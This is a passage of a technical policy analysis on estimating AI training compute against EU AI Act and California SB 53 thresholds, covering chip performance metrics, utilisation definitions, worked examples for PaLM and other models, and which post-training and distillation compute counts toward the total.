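US export controls do weight operations by the length of the numbers. They decide which chips need a licence partly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-adds per second, in trillions. Since each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, the formula is the peak speed in TFLOP/s times the number of bits. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits or 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits. The rule lists TPUs among the chips it covers, excludes speedups from sparsity, and uses the highest value when a chip supports several formats.

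| Chip | Format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Peak × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | BF16 | 459 | 7,344 |
| TPU v5p | INT8 | 918 | 7,344 |
| Ironwood | BF16 | 2,307 | 36,912 |
| Ironwood | FP8 | 4,614 | 36,912 |
| TPU 8t | FP4 | 12,600 | 50,400 |

Ironwood has the same TPP in both formats, so the choice between 2,307 and 4,614 no longer matters. TPU 8t's TPP is about 1.4 times Ironwood's.

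The two measures suit different purposes. An export control concerns what a buyer could do with a chip, and the buyer can choose any format the chip supports. A training threshold is a proxy for what a model can do. If one developer uses a pod for 90 days to do 6.6 × 10^25 operations in BF16 and another uses the same pod for the same time to do 1.3 × 10^26 in FP8, a count weighted by bits would be about the same for both models. The second model would probably be more capable, since FP8 results show little loss of quality per operation.

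TPP could still help someone check a custom chip's peak speed. BIS requires companies to state the total TPP on licence applications for advanced chips, a rule still in the regulations in August 2026. Because TPP is the highest value across all formats, dividing a chip's TPP by 16 gives an upper limit on its 16-bit speed. The applications cover only chips a company wants to export, and the TPP figure is the manufacturer's own claim.

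## Utilisation: the share of peak speed a run achieves

The last input to the hardware-based formula is utilisation. Engineers use the word for at least four measurements, two of which can differ by a factor of two on the same run. The European Commission's guidelines ask for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it.

### Four measurements with one name

The simplest measurement is the share of time a chip is doing anything. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, describe how Google tracks the TPUs it uses for its own work. Its scheduling software records which chips are assigned to jobs, which gives a figure called occupancy. Duty cycle measures whether a chip is in use, and it can be high while the chip repeats unnecessary work or leaves most of its matrix units idle. Monitoring tools for GPUs usually report a similar figure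 called "GPU utilisation". *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that GPU utilisation can stay high while a chip mostly waits for data from memory.

Hardware utilisation is the number of operations the chip performed, useful or not, divided by the number it could have performed at peak speed in the same time. On a TPU, an engineer can calculate it using the compiler's count of operations in the compiled program.

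Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's arithmetic requires and leaves out the repeated work. To calculate it, the developer multiplies the tokens processed per second by the operations needed per token, then divides by the peak speed. The example run's 40% is an MFU.

Two MFU figures may still not be comparable, because some developers leave attention out of the count of operations per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes it, following the researchers who trained Google's PaLM model. If the example run used texts of 8,192 tokens, including attention would raise its MFU from 40% to 42.5%.

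The measured MFU also depends on the tool. For a TPU trace, *CCL-Bench 1.0* calculates MFU by dividing the total model operations XLA recorded by the time those operations were running. This excludes time when the chips were only waiting, so the result can be higher than an MFU based on tokens per second.

The fourth measurement is useful operations as a share of what the chips could have done over the whole time the developer had them, stoppages included. Google gets there through what it calls goodput, which has three parts:

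- Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip-time in which jobs have all the chips they need.
- Runtime goodput is the share of that time spent on progress that the job saved in a checkpoint, a stored copy of the training state. Work lost in a crash doesn't count.
- Program goodput is the time the program would take at peak speed, divided by the time it takes. Google estimates the ideal time from the program's operations before the compiler rearranges them, so it is close to MFU.

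Multiplying runtime goodput by program goodput gives the share of peak speed that one run achieved over all its chip-hours. Scheduling goodput describes how well Google fills its fleet, so it does not apply to a single model's calculation.

The example run shows how much the choice matters. Suppose again that the pod was idle for 10 of the 90 days, and also that repeated calculations added 25% to the model's own operations.

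| What the developer measures | Value | Total if multiplied by all 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Time the chips are busy | 89% | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Hardware utilisation while running | 56% | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| MFU while running | 45% | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| Useful operations over all 90 days | 40% | 6.6 × 10^25 |

Only the last row gives the model's operations correctly. Busy time would put the model above California's threshold.

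### What the Commission could mean

"GPU utilisation" can't mean the share of time a chip is busy here, although that is the literal reading and the figure monitoring tools report. Multiplying that figure by peak speed would assume that a busy chip always runs at its peak. The Commission's examples also assume 50%, which would be a strangely low share of busy time for a language model in training.

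Erben and colleagues, whose study informed the guidelines, define the input as the throughput achieved as a percentage of peak performance. This could mean either hardware utilisation or MFU, but they later discuss it as MFU. The guidelines also suggest MFU, because they let providers leave out recomputed results. The guidelines' figure is an average "for the duration of use", which suggests that stoppages should lower it if the hours include them.

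The most sensible reading is therefore MFU averaged over the same hours the provider enters in the formula. But a provider that used hardware utilisation could argue it had followed the text, since the guidelines say only that recomputation "need not be included". Its total would be higher, so it would be more likely to notify the Commission unnecessarily than to fail to notify when required. A provider that used the share of time its chips were busy as its utilisation figure would overstate its total by much more.

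### PaLM

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022, is one of the few large models trained on TPUs with enough published data to compare the measurements. It is old, but developers of later models have mostly published less.

Google reported that training its 540-billion-parameter model took about 8.4 million TPU v4 chip-hours and 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. The architecture-based method gives almost the same total, since 6 × 540 billion parameters × 780 billion tokens is 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP. Google also reported hardware utilisation of 57.8% and model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 46.2%.

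At TPU v4's peak of 275 TFLOP/s, 8.4 million chip-hours could have performed 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model's operations were about 31% of that.

| Utilisation used with 8.4 million chip-hours | Total (FLOP) | Compared with the reported total |
|---|---|---|
| 57.8% (hardware utilisation) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 times |
| 46.2% (MFU) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.5 times |
| 31% (all chip-hours) | 2.56 × 10^24 | The same |

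All three percentages accurately describe the run, but combining the published hours with the published hardware utilisation would give nearly twice the correct figure, far outside the Commission's 30% margin.

PaLM's two utilisation figures, 57.8% of peak and an MFU of 46.2%, must describe the chips when training was running normally, not an average over the whole period. Jouppi and colleagues write that PaLM sustained the 57.8% "over 50 days". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists the run at 6,144 chips, which comes to 7.4 million chip-hours over 50 days. At an MFU of 46.2% throughout, those chips would have done 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third more than the model's total training compute.

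### Where the rest of the peak goes

PaLM's hardware utilisation was 1.25 times its MFU, mainly because the chips recalculated intermediate results to save memory. The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations per parameter, so repeating all of it would add a third to the count. Repeating about three quarters of it would add the observed 25%.

The gap between hardware utilisation and MFU varies with the training method, even within one company. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model on Nvidia GB300 chips. Pre-training (the main run on a large body of text) needed no recomputation, but in a later phase with long texts, the chips recomputed everything. A developer couldn't safely apply the ratio of hardware utilisation to MFU from the first phase to the second.

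The drop from 46% to 31% comes from lost time. At an MFU of 46.2%, PaLM's operations would have taken 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 2.8 million, a third of the total, must have gone to stoppages, repeated steps and periods when training ran slowly.

Large runs stop often because every chip has to work at the same time. Each group of four TPU v4 chips depends on an ordinary computer, called its host, so a 4,096-chip machine has about a thousand hosts. Jouppi and colleagues considered cases in which each host is unavailable between 0.1% and 1% of the time, and at those rates at least one is usually down. Google built optical switches into TPU v4 machines to route jobs around failed parts, but a failure during training can still send the job back to its last checkpoint.

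Reflection AI has published unusually detailed figures on the time its pre-training run lost to interruptions. The run used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days and recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median wait for the first new training step was 9.7 minutes. The run then took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, and a typical restart lost about an hour in total. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the run's total time. The remaining 23% includes 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes.

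Reflection AI's 77% goodput is a share of time, like Google's runtime goodput, and does not account for how fast the chips ran. Using 77% as the utilisation would overstate Beam's pre-training compute about sixfold.

Failures don't always reduce utilisation this much. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures every three hours reduced Llama 3's MFU by only 1%. At Beam's rate of an hour lost per restart, failures that frequent would have taken up about a third of the run. Either Meta's system recovered much faster or the estimate leaves out part of the loss.

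Counting spare chips is another source of error. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for training and kept the rest for repairs and minor jobs, so someone who counted every installed GPU would overstate the chip-hours by an eighth. Google's engineers found it much easier to run a job on 3,072 of a TPU v4 machine's 4,096 chips than on all of them. Counting the whole machine for such a job would overstate the chip-hours by a third.

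### Published figures on custom chips

The table lists figures for large language models and, for comparison, two Nvidia runs. The last column is misleading without the one before it.

| Model | Chips | Measurement | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 6,144 TPU v4 | Hardware utilisation, normal running | 57.8% |
| PaLM | Same | MFU, normal running | 46.2% |
| PaLM | Same | Model operations, all chip-hours | 31% |
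| Google model, 500 billion parameters | 1,024 TPUs | "FLOPS utilization", not further defined | 72% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Huawei Ascend | MFU | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 | MFU | 38–43% |
| Beam | 6,144 Nvidia GB300 | MFU, normal running | 21% |
| Beam | Same | Model operations, all chip-hours | 13% |

Wongpanich and colleagues attribute the 72% figure to a compiler technique that lets chips calculate while they exchange data, which raised throughput by up to 1.38 times. The 72% figure is the highest here, but it comes from a test on 1,024 chips and may count recomputed operations. A run on nine times as many chips would exchange data across a larger machine and fail more often.

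The 30% that Huawei reported in 2025 and Beam's 21% are both for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, chips have to send each token's data to whichever chips hold the experts it needs, which probably explains part of the difference from PaLM and Llama, which are dense models. The 13% for all of Beam's chip-hours comes from the formula 6PD, where P is 23.4 billion active parameters and D is 23.8 trillion tokens. This gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the chips could have done 2.6 × 10^25 at their peak speed of 2,250 TFLOP/s each.

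Google has released less about its newer chips. According to Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy's slides, Ironwood's SparseCores can handle communication between chips while the main cores keep calculating. Gupta and Mugazambi describe similar aims for TPU 8t, including faster access to stored training data so that the matrix units don't wait for it. Neither source gives a measured utilisation. Better hardware for sharing data should raise utilisation, but each new generation also raises the peak speed used to calculate it.

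Benchmarks can provide some evidence of utilisation. MLPerf Training, an industry contest, measures how quickly systems train standard models. When two systems with the same number of chips train the same model, comparing their times and peak speeds shows which used more of its peak. Jouppi and colleagues report that TPU v4 was 1.15 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 on BERT and 1.67 times as fast on ResNet, an image model, although the A100's peak speed is 1.13 times the TPU v4's. TPU v4 therefore achieved about 1.3 times the A100's share of peak on BERT and 1.9 times on ResNet. This method gives only a ratio between the two chips' utilisation, not a percentage for either, and companies tune contest entries more carefully than ordinary runs.

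### Why 50% is a poor default

Both models for which the Commission assumed 50% utilisation had about a billion parameters and trained on Nvidia chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to aim for more than 40%. Utilisation typically ranges from 20% to 60%, so an estimator might reasonably use a default between 30% and 50%.

One of the Commission's examples shows how sensitive the total can be to utilisation. Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 hours on A100 chips. At 50% utilisation the total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model. At 46% the total would be below 10^23.

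The error is much larger for Beam. Assuming 50% utilisation, its pre-training hours give 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold for systemic risk. The total calculated from its architecture is a third of the threshold. Even assuming 30% utilisation would give more than twice the correct total.

For custom chips, the error can go in either direction. A company that designs the chip, the compiler and the model can fit them to each other. For example, Google engineers can change how XLA handles one compute-heavy operation and test the change on the 150 programs that use the most compute in Google's fleet. This is a reason to expect higher utilisation than on a chip sold on the open market, and the results for TPU v4 support it.

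Designing a chip for AI doesn't guarantee high utilisation. On two MLPerf tests, TPU v4 was more than four times as fast as an AI accelerator from the British company Graphcore. TPU v4's peak speed was only 1.1 times as high, so Graphcore's chip achieved about a quarter of TPU v4's utilisation.

According to Wongpanich and colleagues, programs on a newly introduced accelerator may also start with low program goodput, which rises as engineers adapt the models and compiler to the chip. They illustrate this with a simplified chart and withhold Google's real numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear. The first large model trained on a new TPU could still have much lower goodput than the same model on a chip that engineers had used for two years.

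Utilisation can vary widely on the same hardware, depending on how a run is set up. Jouppi and colleagues compared ways of dividing a language model among 512 TPU v4 chips, and the best arrangement processed data 2.3 times as fast as a novice's first choice. For GPT-3, the best arrangement they found was 1.2 times as fast as an expert's choice. Within each comparison, the number of chips, their peak speed and the model were the same, so only utilisation changed.

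A developer with its own chips doesn't need a default figure during training, because it can measure utilisation directly. It does need a forecast before the main run starts, when the guidelines call for an estimate of total compute. A past run is a good basis if it used the same chip, a similar model and a similar number of chips. For the example run, only a large error in the forecast would matter in Europe, since the pod would pass 10^25 at 6% utilisation. A smaller error could matter in California, where the run would pass the threshold at 60.5%, which is above PaLM's hardware utilisation and below the 72% that Google reached on 1,024 chips.

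### Generating text and reinforcement learning

During pre-training, the whole text is already available, so a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters from memory. When a model generates text, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the active parameters again for each one.

When an Ironwood chip generates a single text, memory limits its speed. Each 16-bit parameter takes two bytes to store and two operations to use, or one operation per byte. Ironwood can read at most 7.3 trillion bytes a second, so it can do at most 7.3 TFLOP/s, about 0.3% of its 16-bit peak. Developers avoid most of this loss by generating many texts together, so that all of them use the same parameters each time the chip reads them. In theory, about 316 texts would keep the matrix units fully busy. In practice, the chip must also read a separate record of each text's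 earlier tokens, which grows as the text gets longer.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks on this phase. Between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generated attempts for each one that updated the model, so about four fifths of the GPUs were doing work that tends to use the smallest share of peak speed. Attempts also paused while the model waited for software tools to finish.

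Reflection AI gives no utilisation for this phase, so any figure is a guess. If the training chips achieved 20% and the generating chips 5%, with four generating chips for each training chip, the average would be 8%. The whole group could have done 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in four weeks at peak speed, and 8% of that is 4.6 × 10^24. The Commission's 50% would give 2.9 × 10^25, which would put Beam above the EU threshold on this phase alone if all the generation counts.

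Training on long texts also lowers utilisation. When Reflection AI continued training Beam on longer texts after pre-training, MFU fell to 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of up to 512,000. Part of the fall may come from the MFU calculation, which leaves out attention. Attention was only about 2% of the operations in pre-training, but its share normally grows with text length.

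Google gave TPU 8i 1.6 times as much memory bandwidth per peak operation as TPU 8t to suit it to generating text. A developer that used both for one model would have two peak speeds and at least two utilisation figures. It should calculate compute separately for each phase and each type of chip, as with a mixed fleet in pre-training, because applying a pre-training utilisation to the chips that generate text could overstate their compute many times over.

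## Which computation belongs in the total

The example run's 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP covers only pre-training. Before release, developers usually fine-tune the model on selected examples and put it through reinforcement learning, and they often train it on text that other models wrote. Some of this work runs on chips that never update the finished model's parameters, and the developer has to decide how much of it to count.

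In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers that they should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. It lists exceptions that "need not be included", so two providers with identical runs could report different totals if only one includes them. For the 10^23 threshold that marks a general-purpose model, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

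SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" alongside the original run. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of leading AI developers, mostly recommends what to leave out.

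| Computation | Commission guidelines | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |
| Reinforcement learning: training on attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | Yes | Yes, on a natural reading | Yes | Not addressed |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |
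| Generating public synthetic data | Optional | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |
| Training a distillation teacher | Optional | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |
| Training a reward model | Optional | Not addressed | No, unless the two models train each other | Not addressed |
| Running a teacher or reward model | Yes, under the general rule | Unclear | Yes, if the output is specific to the model | Not addressed |
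| Merging models | Yes, all the weights combined | Unclear | Yes, with shared parts counted once | Yes, if the parts then train together |
| Failed experiments | Optional | Not addressed | No | No |
| Evaluations | Optional | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |
| Recomputed activations | Optional | Not addressed | Left out by the formula | No |

### Synthetic data

Recital 111 of the AI Act lists generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, among the activities whose compute counts toward the total. The Commission includes the compute for samples that the developer never trains on. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

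Suppose a model the size of the example model wrote 4 trillion of the run's 40 trillion training tokens, and the developer kept one in ten of the tokens it generated. The model would have generated 40 trillion tokens, each taking two operations per parameter because generating text requires only the forward pass. That adds 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 8.8 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would leave the compute used to generate these tokens out of the total.

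Those who would exclude synthetic data generation from the total argue that a synthetic dataset, like a collection of human writing, can be reused to train other models. They also say that the compute needed per useful sample varies with how many samples the developer rejects, and that a company's total shouldn't depend on whether it generates data or buys it.

Variable rejection rates are a weak objection to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, since a developer can log every token its chips generate. Bought data is a stronger objection, because a company that buys text from another firm's model usually doesn't know that model's size or how many samples the supplier discarded. Epoch AI estimates, in an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training.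 OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, generated that data.

Erben and colleagues concede that Recital 111 weighs against their argument for leaving out private synthetic data. For now, a provider that relied on that argument to exclude such data would be departing from the Commission's guidelines.

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a provider may not be able to tell it from other public text. A developer could try to exclude the 2.2 × 10^25 from its total by publishing its dataset, although competitors could then use it too. The answer is less certain in California. Generating data beforehand isn't obviously part of "the original training run", but SB 53 lists what the total "shall include", which leaves room for other items.

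The Commission also exempts failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples, rejects them all and starts again with better instructions can leave out the compute used to generate them. If it keeps one sample for training, it has to count the compute for all 100.

A developer may also train on its model's replies to customers. Those replies are private, model-generated text, so on a literal reading the compute that produced them counts. But Recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities. Answering customers has a different purpose, so the developer would have a reasonable case for excluding that compute.

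### Reinforcement learning in the example run

Suppose the developer in the example run continues with reinforcement learning. The model writes 30 trillion tokens of attempts at tasks, and the developer trains it on 10 trillion of them.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 40 trillion | 6 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Generating attempts | 30 trillion | 2 | 1.65 × 10^25 |
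| Training on attempts | 10 trillion | 6 | 1.65 × 10^25 |
| Total | | | 9.9 × 10^25 |

The total is 1% below California's threshold. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same coefficients, two for generating and six for training, but its method trains once on every token the model generates, so the coefficients add up to eight. With that method, the 30 trillion tokens would take 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as pre-training, and the total would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

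Small items could also use up the remaining 1%. If the model read 2 trillion tokens of task descriptions and tool results during its attempts, those forward passes would add 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total just over 10^26.

A reward model, which scores the attempts, could do the same. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts a learned reward model's forward pass over every token of the attempts. A reward model with a tenth of the example model's active parameters would add 1.65 × 10^24. The Commission exempts training reward models but doesn't mention running them, so its general rule applies. Erben and colleagues would count running a frozen reward model but not training it.

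One developer has applied the Commission's hardware-based formula this way. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes 32 Nvidia B200 GPUs that ran a judging model throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. The developer counted them as a separate block of hardware.

Neither published tolerance for small omissions works well this close to a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. For the example run, 5% is about five times the distance to California's threshold. Erben and colleagues would not require developers to track in detail operations that add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for them. Generating the attempts is 17% of the example's total, so under this rule a developer could leave it out and report 8.25 × 10^25 operations.

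For some training methods, leaving out the compute used to generate training data can miss nearly all of the total. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so search took about 540 times as much compute as training.

Their test is less clear when a developer stores the model's output before training on it. In one stage of training Tülu 405B, the research institute AllenAI used pairs of better and worse answers. In their case study of the model, Erben and colleagues classify the answers as reusable synthetic data, even those the model itself wrote, and leave out the compute that generated them. This stage used only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for the training and the reference model's forward passes. But a developer that generated 30 trillion tokens in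 one batch and trained on them later might claim the same exclusion and leave out 1.65 × 10^25 FLOP, although the timing makes no difference under the Commission's rule.

Fine-tuning can also take fewer than six operations per parameter. A common technique called LoRA freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* assumes that a LoRA update takes at least 85% as much computation as a full update, while the rule for frozen parameters that Erben and colleagues use gives about 67%. For the 10 trillion tokens in the example, these percentages give 1.4 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

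### Telling the work apart on a shared fleet

Pre-training is easy to find in a company's records because it occupies one large block of chips for weeks or months, but the computation that generates attempts may be scattered. A developer with its own accelerators might train on TPU 8t in BF16 and generate attempts on TPU 8i in a shorter number format, using whatever capacity its customers leave free.

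The same chips and software may produce four kinds of output: reinforcement learning attempts, synthetic data, evaluation answers and replies to customers. The Commission requires providers to count the attempts and the private synthetic data, lets them leave out the evaluations and has no general reason to ask about the customer replies. A chip's utilisation figure doesn't show which kind of output the chip was producing. The developer therefore has to label each job with its purpose when the job starts, and record the model version, the chip type, the number format and the tokens read and written, including those it later discards. Reconstructing this from chip assignments a year later would take a lot of guessing.

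Token counts are a safer basis for this work than chip-hours because they don't depend on the chip or on who shares it. Chip-hours are harder to convert because generation tends to run far below peak speed. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. At the reinforcement learning rates, generating the example's attempts would occupy the full Ironwood pod for 45 to 180 days. If it took 180 days and the developer applied its pre-training utilisation of 40%, it would calculate 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP for generation alone, eight times the correct figure.

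*Thomson* calculated compute from chips and time, measuring utilisation at each stage and using the values from some of its runs to estimate the compute of its large model. That model's total was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so an error there had no legal consequences under the 10^25 threshold, but the same error on the example run would have legal consequences.

### How much compute goes to post-training

Post-training is all training after the main pre-training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute when EU negotiators drafted the AI Act, so miscounting the rest could hardly have changed the total.

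Post-training's share of compute has grown since then, though published figures are scarce. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent about 20% of its compute for R1, its reasoning model of early 2025, on post-training. Epoch AI guesses that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, which it believes was the base model. It also estimates that compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast can last only while reasoning training uses little compute, but one more tenfold increase from 10% of pre-training compute would bring post-training level with pre-training.

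Reflection AI's Beam is the best-documented recent case. Its reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, against 3.2 million for pre-training, but it didn't necessarily take more operations. Beam averaged 13% of peak over all its pre-training hours, so if reinforcement learning averaged below about 6%, it took fewer operations than pre-training.

The evidence that post-training now uses most of the compute is weaker. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports second-hand that the coding-tool company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for one model, Composer 1.5, than on pre-training its base. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed compute budget in a controlled experiment. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning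 rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. That model was more than ten thousand times smaller than the example model, so the percentages may not carry over, but the result suggests why developers with larger budgets would devote a larger share to reinforcement learning.

At a third of the total, post-training in the example run is plausible for 2026, and leaving it out would be a serious undercount.

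Some proposals would nevertheless ignore small amounts of post-training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that US officials count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They reasoned that a model's prediction error has to fall by about 2% before the change stands out from noise. Under a well-known scaling law, in which error falls with compute to the power of 0.15, that takes 14.4% more compute:

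0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This rule suits reasoning training poorly because such training can improve performance on particular tasks without a comparable gain in text prediction. Epoch AI notes that o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer, but if the compute estimate is right, the 15% rule would have excluded the training that contributed to it. SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines have no such minimum.

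### Merged and inherited models

A finished model may combine the parameters of several earlier ones. Suppose the developer fine-tunes two copies of the pre-trained example model, using 10^25 FLOP for each, and then averages their parameters. The chips performed 8.6 × 10^25 operations in all, but adding the full histories of the two copies would give 1.5 × 10^26 because it counts the shared pre-training twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once. The Commission asks providers to include the compute that trained the combined weights. It doesn't discuss a shared base, but counting the same operations twice would make little sense.

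The disagreement is greater when the combined models were trained separately. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest model's 10^25 FLOP, because they think combining models mostly pools the abilities they already have. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way. Under the Commission's wording, the total would be 10^26 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum would also add everything together, provided the developer then trains the combined model as a whole. Models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, keep separate totals.

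Developers can also build successive products on one base model. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If the developer in the example run gave its finished model another round of reinforcement learning of the same size, the total would rise from 9.9 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, passing California's threshold without any new pre-training. If the developer instead returned to the pre-trained model and replaced the earlier round, the total would stay at 9.9 × 10^25, because the earlier round would no longer be part of the model. The records therefore have to identify the saved version each phase started from.

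Developers can grow a small model into a large one by copying its trained parameters into a bigger model and continuing training from there. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of 20–76% compared with training the bigger model from scratch. They warned that developers might keep each stage below a threshold while the sum exceeded it. The Commission has since prevented this by counting the compute used to produce the weights that a developer initialises a model with. Growing a model still saves compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos proposed offsetting the saving by lowering the thresholds for such models to between a half and a fifth of the usual level.

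### The distillation loophole

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", either from text the teacher writes or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The student can approach the teacher's performance with much less training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Leading developers commonly use distillation. Meta, for instance, trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one, Behemoth.

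Pistillo and Villalobos argue that distillation and similar ways of reusing models let developers avoid the thresholds. A developer could improve a model that sits below a threshold by reusing it instead of training a larger one. Or it could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that stays below. They proposed two remedies:

- Regulate any student whose teacher is above the threshold.
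- Lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the US.

The danger of distillation depends heavily on which teacher the developer uses. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a distilled student inherits its teacher's abilities, so distilling a model that is below the threshold shouldn't produce one that belongs above it. The techniques that let a student surpass its teacher, kickstarting and reincarnation, come from work on reinforcement learning agents, as do Pistillo and Villalobos' estimates of the compute saved. For language models, the plausible loophole is a powerful teacher that itself escapes regulation.

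The tenfold figure is also uncertain. It rests largely on students being up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student may not match its teacher's performance. In a comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary models for the same performance, a factor of 2.5.

The first remedy would cover very small models. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens under the example model's supervision, would use 6 × 10^22 FLOP in its own training and face the same duties as the largest systems. The second remedy would cover smaller developers. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024, a number that has presumably grown since. They also noted that a team of six developed one well-known distilled model.

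The Commission adopted neither remedy in its guidelines five months later, and said that providers need not count the training of a teacher. Erben and colleagues explain that counting it would be difficult because nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's training carries over to a student. They also note that the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

The exemption covers only the teacher's training. Suppose the example model teaches a student a tenth of its size on 20 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the teacher's forward passes over the same tokens take 1.1 × 10^25. If the teacher's forward passes count under the Commission's general rule, the student's total is 1.4 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. With 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 7.2 × 10^24, below the threshold.

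Epoch AI also treats a compute threshold as a first filter, and expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. On that view, leaving a student model uncounted is a modest problem if the regulator already knows about its teacher. California's law would cover a company that trained a teacher with more than 10^26 operations, even if the company never released it. The EU's law might not, because its duties apply to providers that place models on the market.

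## What outsiders can estimate without the developer's data

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on checking compliance through the chips, notes that the compute thresholds in the EU and the US rely on figures that developers calculate themselves. Developers rarely publish those figures, so everyone else has to estimate them. For recent models trained on custom chips, the estimates are usually too imprecise to show whether a model is above California's threshold.

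### What developers have published

An outsider can estimate the number of training operations from the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, or from the active parameters and tokens. Google published all of these for PaLM in 2022. For its Gemini models, it has published the type of chip and sometimes the size of the pods.

| Model | Chip type | Number of chips and hours | Utilisation | Parameters and tokens |
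|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | TPU v4 | Both | Yes | Both |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | TPU v4 | Only that it used several 4,096-chip pods | No | Neither |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TPU v5p | Only that it used several 8,960-chip pods | No | Neither |
| Gemini 3 Pro | TPUs, generation not stated | Neither | No | Neither |
| Amazon Nova | Trainium and Nvidia, split not stated | Neither | No | Neither |
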